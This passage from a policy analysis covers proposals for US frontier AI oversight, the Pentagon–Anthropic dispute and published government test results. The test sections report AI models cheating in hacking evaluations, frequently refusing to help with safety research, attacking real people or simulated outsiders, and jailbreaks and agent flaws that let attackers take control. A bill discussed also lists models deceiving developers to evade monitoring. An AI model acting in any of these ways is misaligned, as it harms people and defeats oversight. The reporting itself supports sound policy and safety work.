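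The second phase is an approval requirement, although a private body would do most of the work. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough to become binding, or by what measure. This is a serious gap because developers that dislike the second phase could keep finding faults in the tests.

A model would count as frontier-class if it scored above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open or closed. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months, and would eventually write secret tests that developers could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

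Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the body's board and hoped to have it running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). As of December, the largest American developers are instead hiring separate auditors under the White House Accord.

### Other versions of the idea

According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Google had published its own FINRA-style plan in June. Google called the body a "FARO" and, like Hassabis, wanted its rules to cover foreign models. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals.

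Thomas, who has proposed the most detailed design, published a first version in April and a second in July that does more to limit the power of individual companies. The April version would have given each company a seat on the board and charged it fees. Under the July version, the companies would elect a smaller number of industry members, and providers of computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to everyone who uses it.

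Bloomberg revealed the Treasury plan in a July 2026 report, republished by Claims Journal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. It was meant to satisfy both AI companies, which disliked the government's improvised restrictions, and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks.

| | Hassabis | Thomas (July version) | Treasury plan, as reported |
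|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The federal government; no agency named | A new agency built from part of CAISI, in the Commerce Department | The SEC |
| Board | Mostly independent experts, with industry, government and open-source members | Independent members outnumber industry's by two or three | Not reported |
| Funding | Mostly industry | A levy on computing providers | Undecided |
| Models covered | Those above benchmark thresholds | At first, those of developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations; later, a test of capability | Not reported |
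| Power over release | None at first; later, developers need a pass to deploy in the US | Models must pass before deployment, including internal use | Undecided |

Thomas also proposes a safeguard against an industry body that writes one weak set of rules and then stops. The body's supervisor could order it to propose a rule on a particular subject by a deadline. If the proposal was inadequate, the supervisor could write the rule itself. Thomas would also allow American companies to deploy only open models listed on a public register of tested models. That could stop a bank from running an untested Chinese model, but Thomas accepts that determined individuals would still get hold of one.

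The Treasury plan seems to have stalled. Trump had not reviewed it when Bloomberg reported it. In mid-September Gadinis described a version in which the body would report to a Treasury official instead of the SEC (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). A few days later Bessent, arguing against shielding developers from lawsuits, said that they "need to take responsibility for themselves" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). That position would be compatible with an industry body. On 25 September Trump announced that Bessent would not become his AI czar (The Straits Times, *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*, 2026). The accord followed four days later and included no shared regulator. The administration does not appear to have formally dropped the plan, but it has put its effort elsewhere.

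### What a private body could do better

The clearest advantage is higher pay. Thomas estimates that a very good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. At that price, 200 engineers would cost $200 million a year, more than twice the UK AI Security Institute's entire annual budget of £66 million. Thomas concedes that Congress could let an ordinary agency pay such salaries and charge industry for them, but points out that Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these freedoms, while it has repeatedly created bodies like FINRA.

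Industry funding would also protect the testers from annual budget fights in Congress. If American providers sold $200 billion of computing a year (an invented figure), a levy of 0.1 per cent would pay for all 200 engineers. Thomas would have the statute set a minimum and a maximum rate, so that neither the industry nor the supervisor could underfund the body.

A shared body could learn from every developer's models and borrow safety staff from one company to help write tests for all companies. Members would have some reason to support strict inspections, since each wants its rivals examined. If the body could change minor rules the way FINRA does, it could also replace an outdated test in days.

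Starting with voluntary tests would let the body correct a test that wrongly failed safe models before that test could block any releases. This is a good argument for two phases, provided that someone other than the developers decides when the second one starts.

### Paid by the companies it examines

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen (formerly the NSA's chief AI officer), Tabassi (formerly NIST's chief AI adviser) and Duffy, compares an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies had a reason to be generous because the companies whose bonds they rated were paying them. Under the three writers' proposal, developers could pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what "safe" means. Separate organisations with a record of serving the public would run the tests. Each developer would commit both money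 and access for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

A compulsory levy would remove much of the direct financial pressure on testers, because a developer such as the fictional Larch could not cut their pay. Job prospects are a subtler problem, since testers who expect to work for Larch in two years may hesitate to embarrass it now. Nguyen and colleagues recommend conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers in testing. These would probably help, although developers will still be able to offer more money.

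Critics can also point to FINRA's own record. In 1994 a scandal broke over dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, whom FINRA's predecessor oversaw. The dealers had avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. Bernie Madoff later ran an enormous fraud from inside a member firm. FINRA is also close to the industry in ordinary times. The chairman of its board, who praised self-regulation at its annual conference in May 2026, is the chief operating officer of the financial firm Raymond James, according to FINRA (2026).

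Thomas replies that each scandal led to reform. After the first, the SEC required more public representation on the board, and after Madoff, FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers. The SEC has repeatedly concluded that the model's expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh its weaknesses. That is a reasonable defence in finance, where victims can recover some of their money. It is less reassuring for AI, because a body that reforms only after failures might not address the risk of biological weapons until one had caused an epidemic.

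A body with access to every company's unreleased models would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA inspection has produced information that was a national security asset, whereas an AI inspection easily could. They suggest deciding in advance which findings the body will publish, which it will give only to the developer and which it will classify.

### A dozen members instead of 3,000

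The average FINRA member pays about 0.03 per cent of FINRA's budget. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, so each would pay about 8 per cent if fees were equal. FINRA can expel a small brokerage without most investors noticing, but an AI body's board would know that suspending the models of one of the three largest developers would disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices across the country.

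A small membership has some advantages. A supervisor could watch a dozen developers more closely than the thousands of firms among which Madoff hid. Thomas adds that established companies would have less chance of using rules to keep out small competitors, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. The nuclear industry also has few companies and runs its own inspection body.

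These replies deal better with secrecy and unfair competition than with a member too important to punish. Smaller penalties would help with such a member. The body could require extra tests or restrict one dangerous use of Heron, and leave a full suspension to the supervisor.

### Constitutional limits

The American constitution limits how far Congress can hand public power to a private organisation. Broadly, the private nondelegation doctrine requires a government agency to stay in charge. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group, considers FINRA itself unconstitutional, which would rule out a copy for AI. Some conservatives also object that such bodies are unaccountable. The Washington Examiner had attacked them as an "administrative state inside the administrative state", but a year later its *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) concluded that the model may suit AI because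 ordinary rulemaking is so slow.

Courts have tended to object to particular powers of private regulators. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a private horse-racing regulator because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the regulator's rules. Congress responded by giving the commission that power. In a 2024 case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court did not decide whether the rest of FINRA's structure was lawful.

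An AI body would therefore be safest if a public agency approved its rules, could amend them, and reviewed severe penalties before they took effect. If the body failed Heron in Hassabis's second phase, the agency might have to confirm the ban. That would reduce the speed that makes a private body attractive.

Strong supervision would also make the body more vulnerable to politics. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of almost all independent agencies. Gadinis concludes that an AI regulator in any federal agency would answer to the White House. Thomas thinks a private board would still provide some independence, since the president could not remove its members. But a president who controls the supervisor could reject or rewrite the board's rules. Thomas would let the supervisor do this only on certain subjects, require it to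 give reasons and allow appeals to a court. Those limits could prevent crude interference, but they probably wouldn't stop an administration from slowly weakening a body it dislikes.

### Why rivals may need protection from antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose Larch and three rivals agreed not to release any model that can hack water pumps until the manufacturers had fixed the pumps. The four companies' customers would have to wait for better models, and could argue that the companies had conspired to hold back a product. The agreement might be illegal even if the companies meant well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

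On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on a similar theory (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Public statements alone are usually weak evidence of a conspiracy. An agreement written into an industry body's rules would be much easier to prove, and a coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis wants his proposed body to be able to arrange, would carry even more legal risk.

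FINRA's members can follow common rules without the same antitrust risk because Congress wrote the system into law. Thomas wants a similar exception for AI safety. Until Congress acts, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims. Without such protection, the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan would carry the least legal risk if each developer decided for itself how to respond to its test results.

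Any antitrust exception should be narrow, because companies can misuse common standards. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a Supreme Court case, involved makers of steel electrical conduit who had packed a standards meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code. Congress could protect only safety rules that a public agency had approved after public comment, and leave agreements about prices or customers fully subject to antitrust law.

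### Independent auditors and the FRONTIER Act

Developers that hire separate auditors do not have to agree on anything with their rivals. Gadinis prefers this approach, with an independent board writing the standard that auditors apply. He points to international accounting rules. The accounting profession created the first board in 1973, but its members became independent of the industry only in 2001, after pressure from the SEC. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its successor's standards. But it took 28 years to make the board independent, and AI is changing much faster than accounting did.

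The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would give the Commerce Department the supervising role. It would provide for two kinds of checks on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending in three years |
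| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Who chooses the examiner | The developer | The developer, from organisations with a Commerce Department licence |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which sends a redacted copy to officials | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |

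A developer may pay its compliance auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. For the licensed verifiers, the bill would instead have the Commerce Department write conflict-of-interest rules, check each verifier's independence from the AI industry before licensing it, and revoke the licence if that independence were compromised. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent.

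These checks are considerably stronger than those in the White House Accord. Larch could still look for the most lenient licensed verifier, but a lenient verifier risks losing its licence if models it has passed turn out to have inadequate safeguards.

The bill would also require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had happened. Four kinds of event count:

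- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The third category would probably include the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, though the bill does not define loss of control. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

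A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The secretary could issue a temporary order for up to 45 days without first going to a judge, and in most cases the developer could not go to court until a final order replaced it. The Washington Examiner's account, in which a judge blocks the model at an attorney general's request, does not match this part of the bill.

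The bill's standard for ordinary safety is weaker than it looks, because it accepts a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Larch's model Heron would bring $5 billion in benefits and, as in the previous section's example, $100 million in expected harm. On a plain reading, Heron would pass even if Larch could remove most of that risk with $10 million of extra work. A better standard would also require the developer to take every precaution worth its cost.

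The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. That protection may persuade more organisations to do the work, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for carelessness. The bill would not give verifiers the classified knowledge that officials use to judge weapons risks, so even a competent and honest verifier could wrongly approve Heron's biological safeguards.

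## The case for joint work inside the national security system

Private verifiers who lack classified knowledge of weapons could gain it by working alongside people who have it. Some writers on AI policy therefore want governments and frontier developers to work together continuously, with vetted staff in secure buildings. They consider a few weeks of testing before release far too little.

Suppose Larch, the fictional developer, trains its model Heron from January to June and first shows it to officials in July. A spy who copied Heron's weights in May would by then have had them for two months. Officials who had worked with Larch since January might have warned the company about the spy. They could also have begun writing new tests as soon as Heron proved unusually capable at hacking.

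### What the two sides would share

If no one at Larch has a security clearance, the NSA may be able to say only that Heron's filters miss something important, whereas it can tell cleared engineers what the filters miss. But vetting is slow, and the United States normally clears only its own citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. Most of the people who maintain a safeguard at Larch could therefore end up not knowing why it exists.

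Shared secure facilities would let both groups test a model on computers cut off from the internet, using questions too sensitive to send to a company's servers. Research there would probably be slower, since staff could not freely download software or take notes home.

Help against spies is perhaps the least controversial part of the case. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. It concludes that developers would probably need the national security community's help to reach that level.

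### What already exists

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, three days after Executive Order 14409. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats and helping to vet staff;
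- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems;
- security research that companies cannot do alone;
- better physical and digital protection for data centres.

The memorandum also calls for a plan for high-security computing facilities, a range for testing AI in national security work, and a reserve of outside experts. The facilities and the range depend on money from Congress.

Much of the memorandum concerns the government's role as a customer. Agencies must make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system they depend on without their approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act contrary to the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the policy to become a set of contract requirements.

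An agency can waive the termination rule for up to a year, and the memorandum lists testing and sharing threat intelligence among the possible reasons. A dispute between a company and the government over another matter could therefore put those activities at risk.

#### The clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm the flaws that scans find, and decide which repairs are most urgent. Without coordination, dozens of organisations with capable models might each report the same flaw to one overworked programmer.

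CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a clearinghouse that the Treasury runs with other agencies, companies and open-source groups. It receives reports through a platform developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and officials plan to use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos to search for flaws.

This joint work has a clear public benefit, and a developer can take part without giving up control of its model. Repair is likely to be the hard part. After hackers exploited a flaw in the logging tool Log4j in 2021, finding and fixing the affected software took months. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

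#### The national laboratories

OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos shares the machine with the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. By August, Los Alamos had moved Venado to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 on it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI must therefore have allowed a copy of the model's weights onto a government machine, so a developer can accept such a transfer when it trusts the terms.

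The Energy Department has since signed agreements with 24 organisations for its Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them. Some of the commitments are loose. OpenAI's memorandum with the department, for example, commits them to "explore opportunities" for more collaboration.

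Most of this work uses AI for research rather than examining the AI itself, but insideHPC's *Los Alamos and OpenAI Partner on National Security* (2025) mentions earlier projects on AI safety and on the reasoning skills of OpenAI's o1.

### From partnership to a single project

The main written proposals for going further date from 2024 and 2025. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argue that the US government is unlikely to take over developers outright. They expect it to gain control gradually, through measures such as security rules, contracts and oversight of management, because these would meet most of its security needs at a lower cost than a takeover. Their argument assumes that officials can direct a company effectively without owning it, and that the measures add up to a coherent policy. The scattered American arrangements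 of 2026 do not yet add up to one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted much deeper government involvement in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the government to join a national project by about 2027 or 2028, with the leading researchers working in a secure facility. He thought the relationship might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than outright public ownership. He argued that private companies cannot protect their secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that company executives should not command a technology that could decide a war. He also argued that a secure lead would give the United States time to be careful.

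The case for joint work holds only if AI will bring overwhelming military power within a few years and officials will use their lead over rivals to work on safety. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made similar assumptions about the stakes in November 2024. It recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

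In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) of the research group Forethought tentatively opposed merging the Western developers, mainly because a merger would concentrate too much power in one organisation. It would end the race among Western companies, but it might also alarm China and speed up the race between countries. The effect on security is unclear because a single project would have fewer points of entry to guard but would be a much more valuable target.

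If four equal developers pooled their computers, their largest training run could be about four times as big. If each had been quadrupling its computing power every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the merged project would gain about a year on its rivals. It could use that year for testing or to get even further ahead. The case for a single project depends heavily on which its leaders would choose, and a rival government could not be sure of their choice.

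*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, predicts that rival states would see such a project as a bid for dominance and sabotage it. A giant computing site is also hard to hide from satellites. This objection applies less to joint security work, since China has much less reason to attack an American programme that protects water systems.

A forced takeover would also face legal obstacles. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

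### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The United States already combines public ownership with private management at its weapons laboratories. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment and sets the laboratories' tasks, while a contractor hires the scientists and runs the site for a fee. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006, and a partnership of the university, Texas A&M and the research organisation Battelle has run it since 2018. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia.

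Having contractors run its nuclear weapons laboratories lets the US government recruit scientists without putting them on civil service pay, and replace a poor manager without closing the laboratory. The government also preserved some competition by opening Livermore in 1952, partly as a rival to Los Alamos, and scientists at each laboratory now review the other's weapons. A national AI programme could similarly keep two or more teams with access to the same secrets.

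The government bears most of the liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, it covers contractors' liability to the public for a nuclear accident, up to a legal limit, even when the contractor was at fault. Few companies would do the work without this protection, but it weakens their financial reason to be careful. In 1988, Congress added fines for breaking nuclear safety rules.

Secrecy seriously weakened outside scrutiny of the wider weapons complex. In 1949, staff at the Hanford plutonium plant, which General Electric operated, released radioactive iodine for an intelligence experiment. People living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. Federal agents raided the Rocky Flats weapons plant in 1989, and its operator, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Congress had by then created an independent safety board for the weapons sites, but the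 board can only make recommendations.

The weapons laboratories are a better precedent for a new, publicly funded AI facility than for Larch. The government paid for the laboratories from the start and was their only customer, whereas Larch has investors, owns its weights and sells Heron to hospitals.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was one of the government's closer partners before 2026. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and it had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

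These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked its model Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

#### The two positions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could reveal about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

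Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that no supplier should hold a veto over military decisions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more carefully that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

Both positions are reasonable. A commander needs to know that a tool will work, and a manufacturer often knows better than its customer when a tool will fail. But the Pentagon could have ended the disagreement by buying a different model.

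#### The designation

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The designation was the first of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

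The written justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company had been hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael later added that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make exceptions.

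Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Amodei had also told officials that he did not object to the use of Claude in the operation. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael wrote to him about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

The dispute spread to other joint work when the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. But by April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it.

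#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures later that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The appeals court in Washington, citing an active military conflict, refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law. It upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

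| | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may "manipulate" a product and so deny its use |
| Free speech | Officials punished Anthropic for criticising them | Officials excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
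| Notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Any error was harmless, because Anthropic was heard later |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The different definitions explain part of the disagreement. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same events.

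For the majority in Washington, a supplier's motives did not matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is a fair worry, because tests can miss hidden behaviour, but it is a reason for caution with every supplier, since the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other black-box models. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it.

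Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the 2018 law targets deception and subversion and does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

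Her reading seems better suited to a partnership. If openly stated limits can make a supplier a security risk, a developer has a reason to avoid defence work or to keep its doubts about a model to itself. The majority's reading gives the Pentagon more certainty that its tools will do what it asks, but the Pentagon could have got that certainty by choosing another supplier.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

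### Customer, evaluator and regulator

An agency that tests Heron, buys it and can restrict it has conflicting aims. The NSA should want the flaws Heron finds repaired when it acts as a tester, but as an intelligence agency it may want to keep a few of them secret and use them abroad. The NSA kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until someone stole and published a hacking tool that exploited it. In 2017 criminals and hostile states used that tool in attacks that disrupted British hospitals and companies around the world. Letting the Treasury run the clearinghouse reduces this conflict, although the NSA still helps shape its work.

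Joint work also weakens regulation. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. An official whose own department relies on Heron may be slow to declare it unsafe, and Larch may hesitate to admit a fault to its largest customer. A separate testing agency with its own budget would help.

Independent testers could also lose access. If the most capable models moved to classified sites, university researchers could not repeat the government's tests, and foreign bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute might not see the models. The wider field would learn less about how to make AI safe. Officials could classify the details of weapons and publish the rest, but agencies tend to classify too much, because an official who releases a real secret gets into more trouble than one who withholds a harmless finding.

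Concentrated power is the most serious objection to a single project. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays only lip service to civil liberties. A government that controlled the only advanced AI project could use it for surveillance without first persuading a company to agree. During the Anthropic dispute, Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Anthropic could survive losing its defence contracts because it had other customers. In a single national project, the Pentagon would have no second supplier, and engineers who objected to a use could do little except resign.

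## What government testers have learned from the access they were given

All five views of partnership depend partly on how well voluntary testing works. If it already finds the serious dangers, a legal duty to allow testing would mainly extend it to companies that refuse. If testers miss dangers because they get too little time or too limited access, a law would also have to improve the terms of access.

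UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The public has seen detailed results from only some of this work, and from only some of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations. The main published tests of closed models are:

| Models | Access | What testers examined | Main finding | Known change by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
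| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (2024) | Before release, for both institutes | Biology, hacking and software skills | Modest gains in hacking; Claude's safeguards often failed | None known |
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | The product and its safeguards | Security flaws and misuse | Two flaws that together let an attacker take control | OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early Opus 4.5 (2025) | Included one version before release | Willingness to sabotage safety research | No confirmed sabotage, but frequent refusals to help | None known |
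| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Two successive versions | Hacking and sabotage | First model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated attacks | None known |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Hacking filters off, internet on | Hacking | Actions against real people | Later Claude models attacked less, for uncertain reasons |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Hacking filters off, full reasoning | Attacks on outsiders, in simulation | More attacks than earlier OpenAI models | None known |

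Public accounts rarely give the number of days testers had. The clearest figure is for Sonnet 4.5, which outside testers studied for about a week.

### Early tests and repairs

In its first year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available. AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested the two 2024 models, Claude and o1. On a set of public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They published the findings four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's, too late to help customers decide whether to use the models at launch.

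The clearest evidence that testing changes products comes from 2025. That September, OpenAI said CAISI had found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could take over the computer and impersonate the user, and the attack worked about half the time. Anthropic said government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards on many kinds of dangerous request. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

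These accounts come from the developers, who had an interest in presenting the partnerships as a success. They are still good evidence because they describe specific faults and repairs. They also suggest that cooperation works best when a fault is easy to fix and both sides want to fix it. Neither case shows what a developer would do if testers advised it to delay the release of a valuable model.

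### Hacking tests in 2026

UK AISI's best-documented results concern hacking. In its simpler tests, called "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time.

Cyber ranges are harder because a model has to chain many steps across a simulated network. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to The Decoder.

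A newer version of Mythos Preview solved the range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. The AI Security Institute concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, which supports the August framework's reported preference for near-final models.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent (95 per cent interval). Two equally capable versions would produce a gap as large as 3 against 6, in the same direction, almost one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is therefore important supporting evidence that the newer version really had improved.

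Both ranges simulate small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered. Success there shows officials that models can now carry out long attacks with little help, but it does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended bank.

The tests are also becoming too easy. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range UK AISI had built. Once several models can finish a test, it no longer helps officials tell which is the most dangerous. UK AISI has also found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers have to check how a model reached an answer as well as whether the answer was right.

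Government testers have published much less about biological weapons, probably because the details could help an attacker. In October 2026, UK AISI published work on safeguards for open protein models and on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. Both are useful for policy, but neither shows how much a particular frontier model would help someone make a virus.

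### CAISI's evaluations of open models

Much of CAISI's detailed published work in 2026 concerns open-weight Chinese models. NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The same month, CAISI and UK AISI jointly found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in hacking.

CAISI estimates how far a model lags behind American models using a method from school examinations. If many students answer many questions, an examiner can estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student. CAISI does the same with models and benchmarks, which puts all the models on one scale. It can then look for when American models reached a similar level.

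CAISI's published tests of foreign open models help officials follow the competition, but they show little about the value of access agreements, because CAISI can download those models without asking anyone. The agreements matter most for unreleased American models, and CAISI has published much less about those.

### Where access fell short

After the incident of July 2026, British testers wanted to know why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. Their access let them find the behaviour but not establish its cause. They suspected that Anthropic's training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that their evidence for this was indirect because they lacked information about the training process.

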